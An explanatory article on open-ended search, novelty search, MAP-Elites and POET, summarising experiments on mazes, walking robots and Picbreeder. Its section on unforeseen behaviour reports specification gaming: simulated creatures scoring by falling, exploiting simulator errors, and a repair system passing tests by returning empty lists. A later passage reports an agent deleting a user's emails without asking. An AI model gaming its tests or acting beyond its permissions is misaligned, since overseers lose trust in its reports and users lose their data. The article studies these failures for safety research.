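# Open-ended search and novelty search: how they produce unforeseen behaviour in AI systems, and what that means for safety

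## What open-ended search is and where it came from

Open-ended search is a family of computer algorithms meant to keep producing new and interesting results with no fixed end point. With most algorithms in artificial intelligence, by contrast, an engineer picks a goal, writes a formula that scores how close an attempt comes to it, and runs the program until the score stops improving. The results of open-ended search, called artifacts, may be robot controllers, pictures, mazes, computer programs or new methods of machine learning.

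Open-ended search is modelled on natural evolution. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm, which started from something like one simple cell and is still producing new forms billions of years later. Nobody set flight or photosynthesis as a target. They argue that a program that captured whatever makes evolution so fertile might keep inventing buildings, music, proofs or even forms of intelligence. They judged that no program at the time came close to doing this.

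### The evolutionary loop

Most work on open-ended search starts from the evolutionary algorithm, which repeats three steps. The program begins with a population of candidates, usually random and bad. It copies them and makes small random changes to the copies (variation), tests each candidate and records the result (evaluation), then picks some as parents for the next round and drops the rest (selection). Each round is called a generation, and an experiment may run for a few dozen generations or many thousands.

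*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the ordinary engineering use of this loop to horse breeding. A breeder who wants faster horses mates the fastest ones. An engineer instead selects candidates with an objective function, a formula that scores how close each one comes to a stated goal. People who work with evolutionary algorithms call it a fitness function. For a legged robot, the formula might be the distance the robot walks before it falls. The controllers that get furthest become parents, in the hope that some of their offspring will get further still. The loop needs no knowledge of legs, only a way to vary candidates and a way to rate them, so the same procedure works on lenses, electronic circuits and software.

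The evaluator is whatever scores or accepts artifacts. It can be a formula, a set of tests for a program, a trained model, or a person looking at a screen. An agent is an artifact that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next, such as a neural network that steers a robot. Whether an artifact is an agent matters because an agent, unlike a picture, goes on acting after the search is over, possibly in places where nobody tested it.

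### Directed and open-ended search

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) defines open-ended search as any method that aims at continual innovation, whether it uses evolution or another kind of machine learning. The paper contrasts this with the ordinary case, directed search, in which a program improves candidates against one fixed objective function.

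Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, shows the contrast well. Visitors choose the images they like from a set of small pictures, and the site generates variations on them. They can publish the results for others to develop further. The images start as very simple patterns, and the site as a whole has no target. One chain of users went from a crescent-like shape to ones resembling a doughnut and then a dish, and had a picture of a skull after 74 generations.

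Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tested what happens if the skull is the goal from the start. They took six images that Picbreeder users had already found and made each one the target of an automatic search. They kept the same software and mutation method but replaced the human visitor with a formula that measured likeness to the target, pixel by pixel. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation compared with Picbreeder's 15.

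| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

The reason is that an intermediate picture, such as a crescent, may not look like a skull, so a formula that rewards likeness to a skull discards it. An artifact like this, which has little apparent value itself but can lead to something valuable, is called a stepping stone. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of likeness would make the search less likely to succeed, because it would penalize the crescent and the doughnut more heavily. To check that the formula itself could work, they also tested it on an easy case. They supplied the right structure for the simplest image and left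 only five numbers to adjust, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

The comparison is still not quite fair. People chose the parents on Picbreeder, and they notice symmetry and faces in a way that a pixel formula can't. The skull also became a target only after it had turned up, as one of many images that nobody had been looking for. Woolley and Stanley concede that visitors who want a particular picture often find the site frustrating, and that even a person could hardly breed the skull again from scratch. The experiment is good evidence that the steps leading to a complicated artifact can look nothing like it, but it does little to show that open-ended search is the better way to reach a goal chosen in advance. It also shows that whoever runs such a search gives up most of their control over where it ends.

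Since nobody can tell in advance which artifacts will be stepping stones, many open-ended algorithms keep an archive of earlier artifacts. The program may use it to check whether a new candidate is really different from earlier ones, to supply parents for further candidates, or both. Picbreeder's collection of published images supplies parents for new images.

Newness alone does not make a system open-ended, however. A program that prints random dots will never print the same picture twice, but no one would call it inventive. Lisa Soros, who has tried to define the concept, says that observers of an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) built a formal definition on this remark in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Under their definition, the system keeps producing artifacts that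 go beyond what an observer expects, yet studying the earlier ones helps the observer make sense of the later ones. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but meaningless, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might understand them but find nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only to an observer in between, such as an engineering student.

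### From artificial worlds to language models

The first systems built in this spirit were small simulated worlds. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, small self-copying programs share a computer's memory, and a program's only task is to survive long enough to copy itself. Parasites soon appeared among them. Avida, by Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown, is another well-known world of this type. No fitness function selects programs the way a breeder would. Instead, programs compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves successfully remain. Researchers hoped for an explosion of complexity like the one in the fossil record. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed statistics to measure how open-ended such a world is, and Alastair Channon's world, Geb, later passed this test at its highest level. But Stanley and colleagues write that anyone watching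 these worlds could see that they still fell far short of nature.

Novelty search came about partly by accident. Kenneth Stanley was breeding images on Picbreeder from one that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. A few generations later he had a picture of a car. According to Lehman and colleagues, this led him to the idea of novelty search. Lehman and Stanley (2008) turned the idea into a working algorithm in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. The algorithm rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. It needs no artificial world, only a way to measure how much two behaviours differ, so open-ended search could be applied to practical problems. In a maze full of misleading dead ends, it found the exit in nearly every run, while a search that rewarded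 closeness to the exit nearly always failed.

But a maze has only so many places to go. Stanley and colleagues admit that novelty search and its early successors stop producing anything interesting within days, because the problem never changes. Nature has no such limit, which they illustrate with the giraffe. Trees were one solution to the problem of staying alive, and they made possible a new way of living, which giraffes took up. To keep going, a search therefore has to produce new problems as well as new solutions. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes alongside the robots that had to solve them. In 2019 Wang and colleagues published POET, in which obstacle courses evolve together with the agents that cross them. By then interest had spread from the small artificial-life community into mainstream machine learning.

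Researchers long lacked a formula for distinguishing interesting artifacts from merely odd ones. Since about 2022 they have turned to large language models, which learn from huge quantities of human text to produce text of their own. Hughes and colleagues point out that these models can handle both variation and evaluation in the evolutionary loop. A model can rewrite an existing artifact into a plausible variant, and it can also roughly judge what people would find interesting because it has learned from so much of what they write. Such systems have advanced through the technology tree of the computer game *Minecraft* and found new results in pure mathematics.

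Open-endedness comes in degrees, so "endless" is not a literal description. Hughes and colleagues discuss an agent called AdA, which trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks and kept acquiring new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month.

### Three sources of unforeseen behaviour

People who run such algorithms collect stories about them. Lehman and colleagues asked their field for these stories in 2018, received 90, and published 32. "Unforeseen" means at least three different things in these stories, which call for different responses.

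One source of unforeseen behaviour is a badly stated goal. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would walk. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they scored well by falling over, because falling is fast.

Another is a flaw in the simulator or the test. When Sims later evolved swimming creatures, some shot through the water by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator calculated motion in approximate steps, and at high speeds the errors accumulated and gave the creatures energy from nowhere. A better formula for swimming speed would not have helped, because the fault was in the simulated water.

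The third source is real invention. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected that even the best would take one step too many and lose a little of their score. In one run, an organism evolved to count its steps and stop exactly at the end, without breaking any rules or exploiting a bug.

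Toppling and twitching are both cases of specification gaming, also called reward hacking or objective hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the designer intended. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, which might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The step-counting organism is not a case of specification gaming because it did what its designers wanted, though by a means they had not thought of.

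These cases need different remedies. Sims dealt with the falling creatures by letting each body settle before timing began, and with the twitching ones by repairing the simulator. A real invention needs no repair, but somebody has to decide whether it is welcome. A bad goal can be hard to tell from a bad test. GenProg, a program-repair system, was supposed to fix faulty sorting software. Instead, it made the software return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The fault could lie in the goal, which didn't require the software to return the numbers, or in the tests, which didn't check for them.

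The collection doesn't measure how often any of this happens, because researchers sent in the stories they found memorable. Many of the stories also come from directed search with an explicit fitness function. Open-ended search, which is meant to invent things, drops that function and so removes one source of error. But it still runs in a simulator and follows a rule for which artifacts to keep, and a person can get either wrong.

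### The safety question

Early writing on open-endedness mentioned safety mostly in passing, and sometimes with optimism. Stanley and colleagues suggested in 2017 that it might be easier to discover what kind of environment fosters humane values than to express those values mathematically. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues published what was, as far as they knew, the first paper devoted to the safety of open-ended search. They asked whether people can constrain such a search so that its products are safe without losing the creativity that makes it worth running. They thought the main obstacle was that the designer's influence is so indirect, since setting the conditions for a search is more like regulating an economy than designing a product. Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which shows that people can sometimes reshape what evolution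 has made. But cane toads, released in Australia to solve one problem, failed to solve it and caused ecological havoc. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that they offer few confident recommendations.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) returned to the argument in *Position*, this time for systems that use language models, and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They want researchers to deal with the risks before anyone deploys open-ended agents widely, because an agent that keeps changing can drift away from what its developers checked at the start. Their examples are only indirect evidence of this. In one, an agent with access to a user's inbox began deleting emails after the software condensed its working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. That agent was pursuing a user's task rather than novelty. Sheth and colleagues present such cases as precursors,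 since fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

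## Novelty search: rewarding behaviour for being different

Novelty search keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces the objective function with a score for being different. Lehman and Stanley devised it to get around a fault in objective functions that researchers call deception.

### Deceptive objectives

An objective function is deceptive when the candidates it scores highly lead away from the goal; the term doesn't imply lying. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone with a finger in each end tries to pull them out. Pushing the fingers together loosens the trap, even though it looks like getting more stuck. A search that scored attempts by how far apart the fingers were would reject the only move that works.

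Searches usually fail this way at a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than all its close variants even though much better candidates exist further away. Suppose a maze has a dead end separated from the exit only by a wall. Robots rewarded for closeness to the exit will collect in that dead end. To reach the exit, they would first have to drive away from it, but a robot that starts to do so scores lower and leaves no offspring.

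Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive whenever a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Goldberg, who introduced the term in 1987, used it more narrowly for problems where pieces of a solution score well separately but combine badly. On Lehman and Stanley's definition, it is trivially true that directed search fails on deceptive problems. Their further claim that ambitious goals are usually deceptive needs evidence. They make this claim most strongly in a book chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), where they write that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". One of their examples is that humans descend from flatworms, but a breeder selecting for likeness to a human would have had no reason to keep a flatworm.

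Engineers already had remedies for local optima. They could shield unusual candidates from competition, set a series of increasingly difficult tasks, or make candidates compete with each other so that the standard kept rising. Lehman and Stanley grant that these sometimes work. But someone designing a series of tasks has to know the intermediate steps in advance, and contests between candidates often end in mediocre stalemates or cycle through the same strategies. Shielding unusual candidates slows convergence on a local optimum but doesn't change the score that leads the search there.

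### The algorithm

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the few numbers that summarise what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it stood when time ran out. Each round then has six steps:

1. Run every candidate, for instance by letting one neural network steer one robot for a fixed time.
2. Record its behaviour descriptor.
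3. Find the *k* nearest behaviours in the current population and the archive, and average their distances from the candidate's own. This average is the novelty score.
4. Choose the highest-scoring candidates as parents.
5. Make copies of the parents with small random changes (mutation).
6. Add to the archive any behaviour whose novelty score was above a set threshold.

In symbols, the novelty score ρ of a behaviour *x* is

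ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest recorded behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The designer picks the distance measure and finds a suitable *k* by trial.

Suppose that *k* = 3 and that earlier robots ended at (1,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (6,5). A new robot ends at (2,2). Its three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 1 and about 1.41, so it scores about 1.14. Another robot ends at (6,1), where the nearest three are at distances of 4, 4 and 5, so it scores about 4.33 and is the likelier parent. The calculation doesn't use the exit's position, so the robot at (6,1) would be preferred even if the exit were at (2,2). Lehman and Stanley squared the distances in their maze experiments, which would widen the gap, giving scores of about 1.33 and 19.

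The scores also change as the search goes on. A robot that ended at (6,2) would have scored about 4.04 against the original four points, but it scores only about 2.71 once (6,1) is on record. As more robots visit a region, ending there earns a lower score, so selection shifts towards emptier regions.

The program stops when any robot reaches the exit, but this goal has no effect on which robots reproduce.

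Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is more than a slow way of trying everything, because many different networks steer a robot to the same spot and the descriptor counts them all as one behaviour. The possible networks are endless, but the floor space limits the number of distinct behaviours. The search also isn't a random walk, because behaviours similar to those already in the archive earn little reward.

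Critics also object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective, as engineers use the word, describes a region that the search should move towards, while novelty favours no region and depends on what the search has already found. A reader can tell from an ordinary objective function at least what kind of result the designer wanted, but the novelty formula gives no hint of where the search will end.

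### The maze experiments

The main evidence comes from experiments with simulated robots in two mazes, one of medium difficulty and one hard. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the exit. A neural network used these readings to control the robot's turning and speed. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts from small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. They ran NEAT with selection by novelty, by closeness to the exit at the end of the trial, and at random, keeping all other settings the same.

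They ran each kind of selection 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. One evaluation is one trial of one robot, and a run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the exit.

| Selection by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
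| Closeness to exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not reported |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 | not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage of the paper reports four successes for this method instead of three, but the conclusion is the same.) NEAT already includes a mechanism that protects diversity, so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of variety in the population.

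*Surprise Search* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2016) replicated the result in the same two mazes, with a limit of 75,000 evaluations. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 48 of 50 runs, while search that rewarded closeness to the exit did almost as badly as random methods.

Still, the hard maze is a favourable test for novelty search. Its designers put a dead end near the exit so that rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit would lead them into it. And although the novelty score contains no information about the exit, every robot carries a compass pointing at it. The experiment isolates the effect of changing the score, and that effect is very large.

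### Learning to walk

Lehman and Stanley also tried novelty search on a two-legged robot in a three-dimensional physics simulation, in case mazes happened to suit the method. The robot had six movable joint angles, and its network's only sensor input was whether each foot was touching the ground. Each walking trial lasted 15 simulated seconds, or until the robot fell.

Directed search rewarded the distance from the starting point. That score is deceptive because early robots all fall, and the one that falls furthest scores best. Sims's creatures learned to topple over for much the same reason. A robot that starts to swing its legs in rhythm, which it needs for walking, may fall sooner and score worse. For novelty search, the descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second, so falling in a new way was worth as much as walking.

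Across 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for directed search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from directed search walked 6.8 metres. About 80% of the novelty search runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the directed search runs got stuck with robots that took fewer than four steps.

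This comparison is less clean than the one in the maze. The novelty score used the robot's position at every second, while the directed score used only where it finished. Lehman and Stanley argue that they couldn't have included the timing in the directed score without favouring a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but the two searches still used different information. The novelty results also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for the directed search. Somebody who needed one good walker and had time for many runs would choose novelty search, but the case for it is weaker if there is time for only one run.

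### Pictures that nobody could aim for

Picbreeder provides evidence of deception from outside robotics. Secretan, Beato and colleagues built the site for problems where quality is subjective or hard to put into a formula (*Picbreeder*). By the time of a 2014 workshop, it had run for seven years and held almost 10,000 images from over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*. The site keeps every image's lineage, so anyone can look up what a picture of a car or a butterfly came from. Lehman and Stanley report that in most cases even the picture's close ancestors look like something else. Users had kept those ancestors for some other quality.

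Woolley and Stanley's automatic search failed to breed the skull again. They conclude that this "cannot be blamed on the evolutionary algorithm", since the same algorithm had already produced the skull on the site. That earlier success shows that the software could represent a skull, but not whether a different automatic search would have bred it again. It is also not direct evidence about novelty search, because Picbreeder's visitors choose pictures they like, and a picture can be new without anybody liking it.

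### Does complexity follow when simple behaviours run out?

Lehman and Stanley also make a larger claim, that searching for novelty will produce more and more complex behaviour. They argued in 2008 that there are only so many simple ways to behave, so once these are used up, anything new must be more complex. In a maze, for example, the first robots run into a wall and stop. The novelty score then rewards running into a different wall. After a few walls, a robot can only end up somewhere new if it doesn't hit a wall straight away, and eventually it has to find its way through the maze to score at all.

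Novelty search found economical solutions. Its successful networks were about a third the size of those from directed search, averaging 24.6 connections against 66.7 in the medium maze and 87.5 against 272.9 for the walking robot. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search climbs the ladder of complexity more efficiently, but these measurements don't really show that complexity rose over time. Showing that would require measuring behaviour as the search went on.

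NEAT may also be partly responsible. Because it starts with tiny networks and enlarges them, it will find simple behaviours first, whatever the score rewards. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this and expect complexity to rise only when novelty search is combined with such a method. Mouret reproduced the maze result in 2009 with networks that had random structures from the start. So novelty search can solve a maze without growing networks from a small size, but the argument about complexity depends on that growth.

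The best test of the claim is an experiment in which simple behaviours could not run out. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. A robot could then score well by wandering away in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning anything about walls. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and directed search solved it in 2 of 100. In the closed maze, the walls had served part of the purpose usually expected of an objective, because a robot could not behave in a new way without navigating competently.

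Simple behaviours run out only in a confined space, but a confined space also limits the number of interesting ones. Lehman and Stanley concede that after the maze is solved, the search can keep evolving robots that stop at slightly different points on the floor, and that a human observer would find the results underwhelming.

A more modest version of the claim is that novelty search produces candidates that are good starting points for other tasks. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, tested this by measuring how well networks that had solved the hard maze explored a new one. They concluded that the networks had learned something general about exploring.

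Shorten and Nitschke (2014), in *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?*, cast doubt on the related idea that novelty search makes whole populations more evolvable, or better able to produce useful change. They evolved robots in fairly easy mazes with either novelty or directed search, then moved each population to a harder maze to evolve further. Later papers are more favourable, but they measure something else. Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, define evolvability as a candidate's ability to produce offspring that behave differently from one another. Novelty search should favour such parents, because varied offspring are more likely to land in empty regions. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that it favours them even where the space of possible behaviours is limited. A population could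 still do well on this measure and adapt slowly to a harder maze, because varied offspring aren't necessarily useful.

### Harder mazes and rival methods

If ambitious goals are deceptive, novelty search should perform better relative to directed search as problems get harder. Lehman and Stanley tested this on 360 mazes, generated randomly to avoid the suspicion that they were designed to favour novelty search. They evolved small programs instead of neural networks. Each program combined the commands "left", "right" and "move forward" with checks for a wall or the exit ahead. They measured a maze's difficulty by the length of its shortest route, which ranged from 10 to 100 steps, and ran each method ten times on each maze.

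Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than directed or random search, and it made better use of extra generations. But all three methods got worse as the routes got longer, and none of them reliably solved many mazes with a shortest route above 80. Lehman and Stanley conclude that beyond some level of difficulty, it may be futile to aim for one specific goal from a random start, even with novelty search.

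The most direct challenge to abandoning objectives is that splitting them up might be enough. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) rewarded a robot at every moment for the distance it had just moved towards the exit. They divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions and treated the total reward in each region as a separate objective. They then chose parents by lexicase selection, which puts the objectives in a new random order for each parent. It keeps only the candidates that did best on the first objective, then the best of those on the next, and continues until one is left. A robot with a poor overall score can therefore become a parent if it did unusually well in one region, which allows stepping stones to survive.

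The search solved the deceptive maze with 4 or more totals but stayed stuck with only one. The approach also worked on the knight's tour, a chess puzzle in which a knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The puzzle is deceptive because a tour that misses only one square may look nothing like a complete one. With 16 or 64 objectives, the search found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind.

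These results weaken the case for abandoning objectives, but they support the view that deception misleads search, since the search with one undivided objective still failed. They come from only 10 runs per method and a comparison with MAP-Elites, not novelty search. The designer also has to know that location matters to divide a maze into regions, just as they do to choose the end point as the descriptor. But when Boldi and colleagues divided the rewards by time instead, the results on the deceptive maze were about as good, so the method doesn't always need that knowledge.

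Surprise search also rewards difference, but it compares a candidate with behaviours that the program predicts, rather than with behaviours on record as novelty search does. Gravina and colleagues grouped the robots' end points into clusters in each generation. They extended each cluster's latest movement by one step in a straight line, then rewarded robots for ending far from the nearest predicted point. If a cluster moved from (2,1) to (3,1), the prediction is (4,1). A robot that ends at (4,1) scores nothing, even if no robot has been there before, while one that goes back to (2,1) scores 2, although earlier robots ended near that point.

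Surprise search solved the hard maze in 49 of 50 runs, one more than novelty search, and needed an average of 21,390 evaluations, compared with 27,167 for novelty search. Gravina and colleagues present this as an advantage, but they tested many cluster counts for surprise search and chose the one that solved each maze most often, while novelty search kept its earlier settings. The results therefore suggest that surprise search works about as well as novelty search. It produced larger networks, with an average of 44.7 connections compared with 29.8, so searching for difference does not always produce small networks like those in the original experiments.

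### What the designer still controls

A designer who gives up the objective still makes many choices that shape the result, including the robot's body and sensors, the walls of its world, how networks mutate, and the rule for adding to the archive. Some matter little. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to the latest 250 entries, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

The behaviour descriptor matters most, because it determines which differences count. Two robots that reach the same spot by different routes are identical to a search that records only end points. Lehman and Stanley tested several alternatives in the hard maze, and the results are less obvious than one might expect:

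- They recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, which made a descriptor of 400 numbers. Performance did not fall significantly, although the number of possible behaviours was vastly larger.
- They laid grids of 24 different sizes over the maze and recorded only which square a robot ended in. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The worst grid, with just 16 squares, took about three times as long as the original descriptor.
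- They used the robot's distance from the exit as its descriptor. This was much worse, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

The distance descriptor fails because it treats all points on a circle around the exit as the same place. A robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path may be equally far from the exit, and if the search finds the one in the dead end first, the other looks like a repeat. Lehman and Stanley conclude that the amount of detail in a descriptor matters less than whether it hides the stepping stones, which is hard to know beforehand. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* describes the reasons for success and failure as poorly understood and proposes judging a descriptor partly by how likely a candidate's descendants are to reach a given level of fitness.

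Scoring robots by their end points also hides how they got there. Suppose one robot reaches a corner cleanly and another gets there by scraping along every wall. Their novelty scores are the same, so selection doesn't favour the careful robot. Someone who later checks the archive for damage won't find it, because the archive records places but not collisions. Lehman and Stanley advise designers to lump together behaviours that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. This makes the search more efficient, but the ignored differences may matter for safety.

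Adding the harm to the descriptor makes it visible, but the search can then reward it. In the example with *k* = 3, we can add the number of collisions as a third coordinate and assume that all four earlier robots had none. A robot that ends at (2,2) after 10 collisions then scores about 10.07, while one that ends there without touching a wall still scores 1.14. The crashing robot also beats the one that reached the unexplored point (6,1), which scores 4.33. The search rewards difference whether or not it is harmful, so it will breed robots that crash in different ways.

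That is useful for some purposes. Lehman and Stanley cite work by Goldsby and Cheng, who used novelty search to find hidden bugs in software models, where the tester wants unusual failures. But a designer who wants to prevent collisions needs a rule outside the novelty score. Some later versions of the algorithm include one such rule, the minimal criterion, which bars a candidate from reproducing if it fails a set condition.

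## Archives of diverse solutions and environments that evolve with agents

Novelty search ignores how well a candidate performs, and its maze never changes. Researchers have tackled these limits separately. MAP-Elites adds a measure of quality to the search for diverse solutions, while POET keeps making new obstacle courses as its agents learn to cross the old ones.

### MAP-Elites: the best of every kind

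*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm for mapping a range of designs instead of returning only the single best one.

The designer picks a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features to vary, such as its height and weight. These features do the work of a behaviour descriptor, though they can describe a body as well as what it does. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells. The program then works as follows:

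1. Generate some random candidates, measure their features and performance, and put each one in the cell where it belongs. If two candidates land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy and find its cell, which may not be its parent's.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
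5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out or enough cells are full.

Suppose a robot can be short, medium or tall, and either light or heavy, which makes six cells. The program starts with four random robots, A to D, and then takes three steps.

| Robot | Parent | Cell | Speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | short, light | 0.20 | stored |
| B | none | short, light | 0.30 | replaces A |
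| C | none | medium, heavy | 0.10 | stored |
| D | none | tall, heavy | 0.40 | stored |
| E | C | medium, light | 0.20 | stored |
| F | D | tall, heavy | 0.35 | discarded |
| G | E | short, light | 0.50 | replaces B |

Four of the six cells now contain a robot. The fastest robot, G, is a grandchild of C, the slowest of the seven. A directed search that bred only from the two fastest robots would have dropped C at the start. MAP-Elites kept C because it was the only medium, heavy robot.

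Mouret and Clune use the term "goal switching" for when a candidate bred from one cell turns out to be the best yet in another. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did. Vassiliades and Mouret offer an explanation in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018). The best candidates of different kinds tend to have a lot in common, so they cluster in a small part of the space of possible designs, and a small change to one can produce another. They also note that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations.

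Some cells may stay empty for good, either because physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight or because such a robot is possible but the search never finds it. An empty cell therefore doesn't prove that a behaviour is impossible, which matters if someone wants to use the map as a safety check.

The grid makes unwanted behaviour easier to handle than in novelty search. If a designer makes the number of collisions a feature, MAP-Elites will still evolve robots that crash a lot and search for the fastest of them. But it stores them separately from the robots that never crash, so the designer can exclude every cell with collisions. This works only for harms that somebody has thought to measure.

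### A robot that learns to limp

The best-known use of such a map is in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage without first diagnosing it. Engineers usually write a contingency plan for each kind of damage, but this fails when the robot is damaged in a way they didn't foresee.

Before the robot was damaged, they ran MAP-Elites on a simulation of it. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that controlled the joints. The behaviour descriptor was the share of time each of the six feet spent on the ground, in five levels from 0 to 100%. This gave 15,625 cells, and the program filled about 13,000 of them with the fastest gait it found for each. Building one map took 40 million evaluations, or about two weeks on one computer.

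When the real robot slows down, it tries a gait that the map predicts will be fast and measures the result. The program then corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. If a gait that relies heavily on the middle left leg does badly, its neighbours on the map also drop in the ranking. The program chooses the next gait to try based on both predicted speed and uncertainty. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait on the map.

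Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds after adaptation are medians.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

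For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it can't adapt. A better comparison is the same trial-and-error method applied directly to the 36 numbers, without the map. It found no working gait, so the variety in the archive was essential. A follow-up, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016), used a similar store of actions to steer a damaged robot around obstacles to a target.

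According to Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection of stories, the researchers assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground would have to stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air. This gait met the researchers' own definition of the cell. A designer who chooses the features therefore knows which kinds of behaviour the search will look for, but cannot tell from them which behaviours it will find.

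### POET: obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

MAP-Elites works in a fixed world. In 2017, Brant and Stanley showed how to change the world too, by evolving mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce only if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce only if at least one robot solved it. Neither rule pressured a robot to improve once it had solved a maze. The program also threw out any maze that was slightly too hard for every current robot, even if one of them could have learned to solve it.

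*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that also trains its agents. Each agent is a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker, seen from the side. The walker must cross a course of gaps, stumps and rough ground. It earns points for moving forward, loses a few for leaning or using force, and loses 100 if it falls. An agent has solved a course when it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

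The program starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats four operations, though not all of them in every round:

1. **Mutate the courses.** A course whose agent scores at least 200 may produce altered copies, for instance with slightly higher stumps or wider gaps. Each new course comes with a copy of its parent's agent.
2. **Filter the new courses.** That agent must score between 50 and 300 on the new course. A lower score means the course is probably too hard to learn from, and a higher one means it is too easy. Among those that pass, the program favours the courses least like earlier ones.
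3. **Train.** Every agent practises on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** The program tries agents on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, either immediately or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

When the population is full, new courses replace the oldest ones. The pass-or-fail test on new courses is a minimal criterion applied to the problems instead of the agents.

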